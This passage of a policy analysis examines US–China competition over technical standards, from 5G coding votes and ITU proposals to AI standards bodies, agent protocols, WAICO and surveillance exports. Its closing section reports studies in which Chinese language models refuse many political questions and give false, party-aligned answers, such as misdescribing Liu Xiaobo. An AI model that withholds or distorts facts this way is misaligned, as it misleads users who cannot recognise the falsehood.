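### Lenovo and the 5G code

The best-known allegation of bloc voting concerns error correction in 5G. Radio signals pick up errors, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver repair the message. In 2016 3GPP's members had to choose a method for 5G. Qualcomm led the supporters of low-density parity-check codes (LDPC), which the American engineer Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s. Huawei led the supporters of polar codes, a more recent invention by the Turkish scientist Erdal Arıkan. Both companies had worked on their preferred method for years, and the choice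 would affect the value of their patents.

Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, first voted for the Qualcomm-led proposal and later for the Huawei-led one, according to ITIF. 3GPP eventually adopted both methods, and every 5G phone uses them. LDPC, which Qualcomm's side backed, protects users' data, which makes up most of the traffic. Polar codes, which Huawei's side backed, protect the short control messages between a phone and the network.

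The dispute became a public scandal in China only in 2018, when internet users accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei in the first vote. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, replied that Chinese companies "should be united and cannot be played off one another by outsiders". ITIF takes this to mean that he put China's interests above Lenovo's. The episode suggests that a Chinese company can face a backlash at home for voting against Huawei, but it doesn't show that officials ordered the switch. Liu was answering an angry public about 18 months after the vote, and Lenovo may have had technical or commercial reasons to change sides.

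Schaefer and Pletka go further and write that Beijing told Chinese companies to block consensus on 5G coding even against their own interests. They also write that delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. They describe this as happening at the ITU, but 3GPP made the decision on coding. Formal votes on standards are also very rare at the ITU, as Campos's account of its procedures showed. If delegates did have to photograph their ballots, this more likely happened in an election for a post than in a vote on a standard.

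There is one other report of direct orders. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call this a blatant violation of the rules, but they don't identify the proposals or say who objected or whether Huawei won. The report is therefore evidence of pressure, but not that the pressure worked. If one of the meetings was about 5G coding, this may be the same event as in the Lenovo story.

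Such orders could have only a limited effect at 3GPP, where a proposal needs 71% support to pass a formal vote. In ITIF's 2021 figures, 128 of the 710 members had joined through China's standards association. If all 128 voted together, they would have 18% of the votes, too few to pass or block a proposal without allies. Companies that regularly miss meetings lose their right to vote, so a disciplined group could have a larger share of the vote in a thinly attended meeting. But it would still need support from companies that Beijing doesn't control.

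### Cameras and a new internet protocol

Standards for facial recognition are more political than those for error correction. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond engineering and came close to recommending how governments should use the technology. The Trump administration made a similar complaint about Chinese companies in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

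The companies had a commercial motive. Some governments in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, so a supplier whose cameras already meet a new standard has an advantage there. Teleanu also reports a concern that Chinese participants could misuse standards to promote technologies that threaten human rights. Both concerns can be valid, because a company can profit from equipment that a government uses for repression.

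Once a facial recognition proposal becomes an ITU work item, it has a good chance of approval. Of the 2,766 work items that Exovera counted, only two ended as "not approved", though the ITU dropped or postponed others. The ITU shows contributions and meeting records only to members, so the public can't easily follow the debate, which is a good reason for democratic governments to attend. A city doesn't need an ITU standard to buy surveillance cameras, and it can ignore one that exists. A standard could make the purchase easier to justify, but the sale of the equipment affects the people being watched more.

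Huawei's "New IP" was more ambitious. The Internet Protocol (IP) defines the packets in which data travels across the internet and the addresses to which they go. Almost everything people do online depends on it, and the IETF has looked after it for decades. In September 2019 Huawei asked the ITU to begin work on a successor. It argued that the existing internet could not support the networks of the future, and it proposed three main improvements:

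- guaranteed quality of service, where today's internet only does its best to deliver each packet;
- security features in the network itself;
- flexible addresses, so that very different kinds of network could connect.

In March 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that the design included tracking features and a "shut up command" for cutting off communications. Vint Cerf, one of the original designers of the internet's protocols, ridiculed the idea. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, urged American delegates to oppose it, partly because both organizations disliked redesigning the internet from the top down. Several member states objected at the ITU, and the proposal failed before the ITU began writing a standard.

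Many Western commentators saw New IP as an attempt to build authoritarian control into the internet. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, Mueller and Yoo doubt this for two main reasons. First, China doesn't need a new protocol to censor its own internet. It already licenses websites, controls the points where Chinese networks meet foreign ones, requires users to register under their real names and holds companies liable for what users post. Second, the proposed features fit China's industrial plans, which call for networks that can run factories and vehicles, and Huawei would have sold the equipment. Mueller and Yoo conclude that an economic motive is at least as plausible as a political one.

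Their first argument is stronger for China than for other countries. A government without Beijing's censors and control points might have welcomed a network with those powers built in, as many critics feared. But New IP would have needed widespread adoption to have this effect. Mueller and Yoo point out that the ITU had tried before to replace the internet's core protocols, but its alternatives did not gain lasting use. Even with ITU approval, Huawei would have had to persuade network operators around the world to replace a system that worked.

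Whatever Huawei's motive, New IP is the clearest test of whether China can push a politically contested standard through the ITU. The proposal failed, even though the ITU was the standards body where China was strongest. Chinese engineers have since become more active at the IETF. Mueller and Yoo take this as a sign that China increasingly accepts the way the internet already develops, with engineers making gradual changes and companies deciding whether to use them.

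### Fifteen submissions from American industry

Four well-known cases can't show how common manipulation is. In 2021 NIST asked American companies and organisations for comments on China's influence. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) reviewed 15 submissions from private-sector organisations, most of them industry associations. One described a specific instance of undue influence by Chinese participants, and two more asserted that there was a problem but gave no examples. Most of the others did not believe that China was manipulating standards bodies or breaking their rules.

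American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise in private that Chinese participants usually followed the rules and didn't seem to act as a coordinated group in most industries. They said that some Chinese proposals were good and that committees quickly dismissed the weak ones.

This evidence is useful because it comes from competitors of Chinese companies, who have some reason to complain about them. But fifteen submissions are a small sample, and an industry association may not know what happened in a particular meeting. Its members may also have kept quiet because they sell to China, or because they feared that Washington would respond with rules they liked even less. Sheehan and Feldgoise call their conclusion tentative and recommend a wider survey.

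The associations were more worried about fair competition than about cheating. More than half thought China's political system led its companies to take part more than the market alone would justify. Twelve of the 15 wanted the US government to help pay for American participation. That request served their members' interests, but participation is a real cost, especially for small companies.

Ten of the 15 also wanted looser export controls. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019, many American companies feared that discussing technology in a committee with Huawei would break the law. They withdrew from working groups where Huawei was active, which left it with fewer American competitors there. The department later allowed companies to share some technology for standards work, but the ten associations thought the exemption was too narrow.

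### Where the safeguards are weaker

Concern about bloc voting is most reasonable at the ITU. Baron and Kanevskaia warn that bodies with one vote per country are vulnerable to "packing the vote", because a powerful member can lobby governments that have little stake in the technology. The Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade group, did not think Chinese misconduct was widespread, but it advised Washington to watch the ITU closely. Exovera found that most industry experts trusted the rules of ISO and IEC and saw the ITU as the exception.

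Even a large bloc of governments friendly to China can't force a standard through the ITU against determined opposition, because one or two states can block it. The bloc has more influence in elections for senior posts, where a majority is enough.

The greater danger is that opponents don't attend. Some American companies left the ITU because of the many weak Chinese proposals, and others had long preferred bodies run by industry. Baron and Kanevskaia think this lack of Western interest helped create the opening that Chinese companies filled. China's large share of ITU work therefore partly reflects how little others wanted to do there. That share could still matter in countries that turn ITU standards into national rules.

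China can also use standards to protect its own market, as the case of WAPI shows. In 2003 it announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to support WAPI. Only selected Chinese companies held the technical details, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with them to sell their products there. China suspended the plan in 2004 after American protests and then asked ISO to approve WAPI as an international standard. ISO's members rejected it in 2006 in favour of the IEEE's design.

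ISO's rejection kept WAPI out of the international Wi-Fi standards, but phones sold in China still came to support it. From 2009 Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers complied so they could sell there. ISO approval would have given Beijing a better defence under trade law. Sheehan and Feldgoise fear that Beijing could get this kind of defence more easily from the ITU. Such protection harms foreign companies and Chinese customers, but it doesn't bind other countries.

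The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, lets Chinese companies spread standards without going through a standards body. Chinese lenders often finance a railway or network on condition that the buyer uses Chinese equipment. If the equipment follows a design that only Chinese companies use, the buyer has to return to them for repairs, spare parts and extensions. The design becomes a de facto standard in that country, and each extension makes it more expensive to replace.

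By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, according to Clingendael. Clingendael expects countries that adopt Chinese standards to support them in international bodies later. Sheehan and Feldgoise, however, describe many of the agreements as largely ceremonial, and Chinese standards experts said they had "no substance". Sheehan and Feldgoise found only a handful of documented cases of lock-in, all involving railways. There may be more, since lenders and borrowers have little reason to publicise such terms.

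These partnerships could also affect some bodies much more than others. Nearly every country has a vote at the ITU, so support from dozens of governments could help a Chinese candidate win an election. Companies vote at 3GPP, where ITIF found only two members from Africa and 18 from the Middle East. A Kenyan ministry that buys a Chinese network has no vote at 3GPP, but it may depend on Chinese engineers for as long as it keeps the equipment.

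## Where are the international rules for AI being written now?

Several forums write the international rules for AI, and neither the United States nor China controls most of these forums. An American body runs the main formal committee, and American companies designed the most widely used protocols for AI agents. The European Union is preparing the standards with the most legal force. China spent two decades gaining influence in the older bodies and has now founded its own organisation, which has not yet published any standards.

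### The ISO/IEC committee

ISO and IEC created their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat and Wael Diab will chair the committee until the end of 2027. Diab was a senior director at Huawei when he took the post, so he would probably have been counted under the United States in a tally of posts by country but under China in a tally by employer.

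The committee has five main working groups, and experts from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China have each led one. The Chinese-led group deals with computing methods. The Irish-led group on trustworthiness covers the more political subjects, such as bias and risk.

iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a reseller's catalogue, lists 45 published standards from the committee. That is a small part of the field, since Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. The most widely used of the 45 include a common vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Others are much more technical. One describes how to use mathematical proofs to check that a neural network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee,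 also lists projects on human oversight and on the safety of machines that contain AI.

Nobody has to follow these standards unless a law or contract requires it. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business have done, mainly to reassure customers.

ISO doesn't publish who leads each project, so the Chinese and American shares of these roles are hard to establish. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* ranks China as the most active participant in ISO and IEC, but that ranking covers all of their work, from screws to ships, not just AI. Project editors matter because, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026), they carry out the work programme between meetings, together with the chair and the heads of the working groups.

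The committee's American secretariat did not give Washington a veto over a Chinese proposal in October 2024. The committee asked its manager to open a twelve-week ballot on the proposed standard, which covers how to describe machine-learning models, and supported Wanzhong Ma of China as editor. The resolution passed although Britain and the United States objected and seven countries, including France and South Korea, abstained (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). The proposal could still be rejected in the ballot, and the resolution doesn't give the objectors' reasons, which may have been purely technical.

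China has many people to draw on for this work. Its national committee on AI standards mirrors SC 42 and has its secretariat at the state-run China Electronics Standardization Institute. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended the committee's meeting in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2026). Few countries could gather that many people, though high attendance does not guarantee success in international standards work.

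### The ITU

The ITU's AI work has stayed closer to telecommunications. One of its standards, from 2019, describes how to build machine learning into a mobile network, including where to collect data, where to run the model and how its results should change the network's settings. ITU standards are voluntary too. The ITU also holds the annual AI for Good summit in Geneva, which attracts many more people than a standards meeting but doesn't approve standards.

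The member states of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) set its mandate and elect its leaders at a plenipotentiary conference every four years. The 2022 conference adopted its first resolution on AI, which tied the ITU's AI work to telecommunications and information technology. The next conference, scheduled for November 2026, could widen that mandate. China would have more to gain from this than the United States because it does a much larger share of the ITU's technical work.

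### Europe's standards for the AI Act

European standards have a more direct route into law. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to support the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has its secretariat in Denmark. Once the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that companies following it meet the corresponding duties.

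JTC 21 has adopted some of SC 42's work, including the vocabulary. But the Commission's researchers found that ISO's risk standards mainly covered risks to an organisation's own goals, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 is therefore writing its own standards for managing risk and quality. It missed its original April 2025 deadline, and the delay helped persuade the EU to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

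Only the national standards bodies of the EU and its closest partners can vote on standards that the European Commission has requested. The EU adopted this rule in 2022, partly out of concern about foreign companies' influence. American and Chinese companies such as Microsoft and Huawei can still help draft the standards by sending engineers through a European country's national body, but the US and Chinese governments have no vote. Companies from both countries will have to meet the AI Act's requirements if they sell high-risk systems in Europe.

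Independent experts drafted a separate code of practice for the European Commission, published in July 2025, that covers the strongest general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

### How AI agents learned to talk to each other

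Companies have moved much faster on AI agents than any of these committees. Agents need a way to use other programs and a way to work with other agents. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to other programs.

Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room. The application that runs the agent requests a list of the booking system's functions, which describes each function and the information it needs. The model picks a function, the application sends the request in the agreed format, and the booking system returns the result. Connecting ten AI assistants to 100 programs could require 1,000 separate connections without a common protocol, but only 110 implementations with one, because each assistant and each program has to support the protocol only once.

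In April 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to decide whether to send it a task. Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation.

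About a year after Anthropic published MCP, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all begun to support it. Their choice fits the game in which the other players adopt the first mover's design. It is probably the best evidence so far for the leadership argument in AI, and MCP is a connection standard, the kind for which one would expect the argument to work.

But the Americans' reward is small compared with the royalties from a mobile standard, because MCP is free and anyone may copy and change it. Chinese companies can also contribute. In October 2026, according to the Global Times (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation announced that it was taking on OpenAI's Open Responses, which handles communication between applications and models, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox, which provides isolated environments for running agents. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and was arguing for cooperation,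 but anyone can look at the two projects.

The foundation's location gives Washington some power over who takes part. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux operating system removed about a dozen Russian developers from their posts because of sanctions. A future sanctions order could similarly affect Chinese engineers who work on agent protocols. Chinese companies could still use the code already published and develop their own version, though the two versions might gradually become incompatible.

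### American and Chinese plans for agents

In February 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The government leaves most of the writing to companies, as it usually does with technical standards, and the initiative doesn't require anyone to use the results.

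The Chinese state plans to supplement TC260's guidance on agents' identities and permissions with a mandatory domestic standard on agent safety. Chinese engineers have also made proposals abroad. Chinese developers lead the open-source Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents find each other and prove their identities. Chinese telecommunications companies have submitted drafts on similar subjects to the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft and most drafts never become standards.

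The US and Chinese governments both want AI agents to have reliable identities. A bank, for example, needs to know whether an agent that asks for a transfer really acts for the customer. But a system that records the person behind every agent could also let the police track what that person asks agents to do. A rule on who can look up an agent's owner is therefore much more politically important than a format for booking meeting rooms.

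The designers' nationality doesn't reliably predict how they will handle agent identity. The Agent Network Protocol, which was developed in China, lets an operator publish an agent's identity on its own website, so it doesn't need a central register that a government could control. The Chinese government could still require a register inside China, whichever protocol Chinese companies use. American companies would be freer to contest a similar demand from the US government.

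The ITU now has an initiative on trust and identity for people and agents. The initiative's co-chair, Debora Comparin, told the Global Times that Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards. The initiative might help governments outside the Linux Foundation's projects, but companies have little reason to wait for it because their products already use existing protocols.

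### Groupings of governments

Governments are also joining AI bodies whose main work is not setting standards. IAPP (2026), a publication for privacy professionals, counted 24 signatories of the American-led Pax Silica in July. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had 38 by November.

| | Began | Main subject | Can it bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, if they ratify it |
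| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Assessing the evidence and discussing policy | No |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | No |
| WAICO | July 2026 | Cooperation on civilian AI | Not clear yet |

The convention is the only one of the four that clearly creates legal duties for states. In an August commentary on WAICO's founding agreement, the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) noted that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it.

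### China's new organisation

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight more that joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. Some members, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, hold competitive elections. The 37 countries contain roughly two-fifths of the world's people, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites. China accounts for more than 40% of their combined population.

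Signing the agreement doesn't bring it into force, but Magliveras explains that only three ratifications are needed. In November, China became the first signatory to approve the agreement, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported. The Russian government has accepted it too. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date when both the agreement and Russia's own decree took effect. If that date applies to the whole agreement, at least one country besides China and Russia must have ratified it.

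WAICO's powers over standards are vague. One of its functions under Article 3 is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, calls this "harmonizing technical standards". Either phrase could mean anything from exchanging documents to adopting the same test for every chatbot. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules, but the functions he lists do not include an explicit power to impose a standard on a member.

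A council of all members makes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership must attend. With 38 members, a meeting needs at least 26, and if only 26 attended and all voted, 18 could pass a decision. China has one vote, so it needs other members' support to pass anything.

Its influence is more likely to come from money and staff. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the agreement allows companies, governments and individuals to contribute funds with the council's approval. According to a summary by Caixin Global (2026), China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, new centres for applying AI, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. Critics base their case on such activities. CEIAS, a Central European research institute, argues that organisations gain influence by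 training officials, bringing governments together and setting technical standards. Cronin, of the Hudson Institute, warns of a "tech trap" in which China's AI system becomes harder to leave as a country adopts more of it, from chips to standards.

The promised training is modest. If the 5,000 places were spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight a year. Even that few officials could matter in a small ministry with no AI specialists, particularly if they later drafted its rules. It is less certain that they would bring home Chinese rules, because a course on using AI in farming has little to do with TC260's list of forbidden answers. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

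WAICO standards might also qualify for some status under the WTO agreement, which favours standards from bodies open to all WTO members. WAICO is open to all states, but its council has to approve each application, so an opponent could dispute that its standards qualify. The question will remain theoretical until WAICO publishes a standard.

### Pax Silica and the American export programme

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals and other things AI needs, according to EU Tech Loop's *Competing for AI influence*. India joined in February 2026. The group doesn't write technical standards for AI, and its members can regulate chatbots as they like. It could affect rules indirectly if members agreed on who may buy advanced chips or how to protect the data centres that house them.

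The American AI Exports Program is closer to the White House's idea of setting standards through the largest ecosystem. Trump ordered it in July 2025 to put the Action Plan's export packages into effect. In February 2026 officials said that companies from partner countries could join the packages. A government that bought one would also get the American companies' technical interfaces and security practices, which could become de facto standards there without the government having to copy American law.

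American support is selective and can change quickly. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* contrasts Washington's approach with Xi Jinping's offer to help developing countries in general. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic said it had to restrict foreign access. Washington may have had good security reasons, since strong models can help with cyber attacks. But a minister in Jakarta or Nairobi could reasonably conclude that depending on American models alone was unwise.

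China may not be a more reliable supplier. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. Chatham House considers downloadable models important to China's attempt to shape the rules, so limiting them would make WAICO less attractive.

### The United Nations

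The UN forums include nearly every country but have the least power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel's first product is a preliminary report that aims to assess the evidence without an optimistic or pessimistic slant, summarised in the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). The dialogue first met in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and Magliveras sees no discussion of a UN treaty to regulate AI.

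WAICO's founding agreement commits it to promoting convergence with the UN's work. This commitment could let China bring positions agreed in Shanghai to the UN with the support of dozens of governments. It could also limit WAICO, because members such as Brazil may not want a rival to the UN. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology, which applies to both China and the United States.

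### Kazakhstan and Malaysia

Kazakhstan has moved closer to both China and the United States. It was a founding member of WAICO, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the organisation's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China. Eight months earlier, in November 2025, his government had signed an agreement on critical minerals with the United States and announced plans for a $2 billion AI centre with Nvidia, whose chips China can't supply.

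That same month Tokayev signed a national AI law that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's act does. Kazakhstan has taken training and diplomatic standing from China, chips from the United States and an approach to regulation from Europe, and so far none of these choices has required it to give up another. It also has a vote in SC 42.

Malaysia has had less freedom. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would run a national AI service on Huawei chips with a DeepSeek model. She withdrew the statement almost at once, after it attracted attention in Washington. In July Malaysia began to require permits to export American AI chips, which American officials suspected were reaching China through Malaysia. Yet a year later Malaysia became a founding member of WAICO. American and Chinese companies both use data centres in the southern state of Johor. Malaysia's own guidelines on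 AI ethics are voluntary.

Malaysia's neighbours have made different choices. Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are not on SESEC's list of members, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Vietnam joined, though the acting head of its embassy in Beijing signed for it, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Laos, by contrast, had sent its deputy prime minister to the founding ceremony.

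### Two blocs or many memberships?

Chen (2026), in *AI Diplomacy Divides the World*, predicts that Pax Silica and WAICO will probably force countries to choose sides. The membership lists partly support this. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, notes that WAICO does not include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia or any EU member. But the EU already has its own AI law, which is an obvious reason to stay out that has little to do with Washington.

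The evidence for rival blocs is strongest in hardware. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft, which shows that a country's main AI company may have to choose between Chinese and American suppliers if it wants the best American chips. Malaysia's retreat over Huawei supports the same conclusion. Washington can enforce this choice because it controls access to those chips, which are scarce.

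A country can take part in several rule-making forums at once. China, the United States, Russia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and most of the larger EU countries take part in SC 42. Chinese and American companies use the same agent protocols. In September 2026, ministers from the Group of 20, including China's, agreed on a statement that covered technical standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Such statements are usually too general to show which side a country supports. The patent agreement that Qualcomm and Huawei announced in October is harder to dismiss, because it covers AI as well as 5G and involves valuable property.

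Most of this is better described as hedging than as a split into two blocs. For now, a government can train its officials in Shanghai, buy its chips from Californian companies and copy the EU's AI law. That could end if WAICO adopted tests that shut out American models, or if the US government made chip sales conditional on leaving WAICO, but neither had happened by November 2026.

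## Do exported AI systems carry their makers' political rules?

A government can buy a Chinese camera network or download a Chinese language model without joining WAICO or adopting a Chinese standard. Critics of these exports fear that buyers will get better tools of repression, absorb the maker's ideas about what citizens may say and do, or become dependent on the maker. They often make these claims together. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), for example, the House Select Committee on the CCP accuses DeepSeek's app of sending data to China and its model of manipulating information as Chinese law requires.

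The claims that exported AI helps governments repress people, spreads Chinese political ideas, and makes buyers dependent on China each need their own evidence. A dictator can use surveillance cameras without adopting Chinese ideas, and a democracy can depend on a Chinese supplier and still hold fair elections. There is good evidence that surveillance systems help governments that already want to repress. Chinese language models do carry political rules abroad, but those rules mainly protect China's government rather than the buyer's.

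### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI works as a tool of political control comes from China itself. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues compared almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. In the quarter after unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

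It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protests, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, since people protest more on fine days and the weather doesn't depend on what police buy. In areas that had already bought more facial recognition, fine weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere, so the systems probably discouraged people from protesting.

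Companies that won police contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Repression at home may therefore have helped China's surveillance industry compete abroad.

The count of unrest relies on news reports, which Chinese censors can suppress. The results also may not apply to other countries. China has a large police force that can act when a camera recognises somebody. The same equipment may achieve much less in a city with few officers and frequent power cuts.

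### Who buys surveillance systems

For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues collected 1,636 AI export deals with buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies 215. The gap was wider in facial recognition, with 201 Chinese deals and 128 American ones. Each deal counts equally, whether it covers a whole city's cameras or a single building's.

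Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of domestic unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in purchases of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technology. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

This could mean that the exports make countries more authoritarian, but a ruler who fears an uprising may buy cameras, arrest journalists and pressure judges in the same year, all as part of a crackdown already planned. The link with unrest fits this second explanation well, because it suggests that buyers turn to Chinese suppliers when they feel threatened. The exports could still matter a great deal, because they could help a repressive government find its opponents and so do them more harm.

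Many governments have reasons besides political control for buying Chinese surveillance systems. The political scientist Sheena Greitens found in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) that at least 80 countries, including democracies, had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. Countries were more likely to adopt them if they were strategically important to Beijing, but also if they had high crime rates. Warnings about authoritarianism are unlikely to dissuade officials who want to reduce crime. If Greitens is right, democracies that object to Chinese systems would do better to offer another way of reducing crime.

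The systems may disappoint these buyers. Huawei claimed that its "safe city" network had cut crime in parts of Kenya by 46% in a year. But Kenyan police figures showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa, according to *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019) by Hillman and McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

Western companies also sell such tools. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries he studied. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32. About half of advanced democracies used the technology. Israel's NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware, which can read a phone's messages, to governments including those of Mexico and Hungary. European companies have also supplied China. Amnesty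 International reported in 2020 that a French company, now called Idemia, had sold facial recognition equipment to the Shanghai police.

If Chinese companies left the market, buyers could still turn to other suppliers, though probably at higher prices. Some of those suppliers would face more scrutiny from courts and journalists at home. Democracies could reduce the trade more convincingly if they applied the same export rules to their own companies.

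Uganda shows that a system's advertised purpose may do little to limit its use. The government bought a Huawei camera network to fight crime, and in 2020 the police said they had used it to identify people who protested the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. A year earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan officials get into Wine's encrypted messages, which Huawei denied. But President Yoweri Museveni had been in power since 1986, long before his government bought the cameras.

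There is much less evidence that buyers absorb Chinese political ideas along with the equipment. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding cites Mueller and Yoo's objection that the fear of this repeats the mistaken American belief that the internet would make China democratic. Training might spread ideas more effectively than hardware, and both China and the United States offer it. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes trainees from Indonesia and Laos learning about industrial automation and "the Chinese perspective on AI" in Suzhou, and an American-sponsored centre in Burkina Faso teaching digital skills based on American technology. To show that either course changes policy, a researcher would have to compare the rules trainees later wrote with those written by similar officials who had not taken the course.

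### What Chinese language models refuse to discuss

Language models, unlike cameras, may give answers that take a position on political subjects such as Taiwan. The closest comparison of Chinese and American models is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media.

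The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the questions when asked in Chinese. Baichuan's model refused 60%, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution can't explain the whole difference. All the Chinese models except DeepSeek's dated from 2023, so the study is better evidence about the early effects of Chinese regulation than about the models of late 2026.

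DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer is worse than a refusal, because a user can recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but somebody who has never heard of Liu may believe the false description.

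CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. The test had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In the September 2025 results, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

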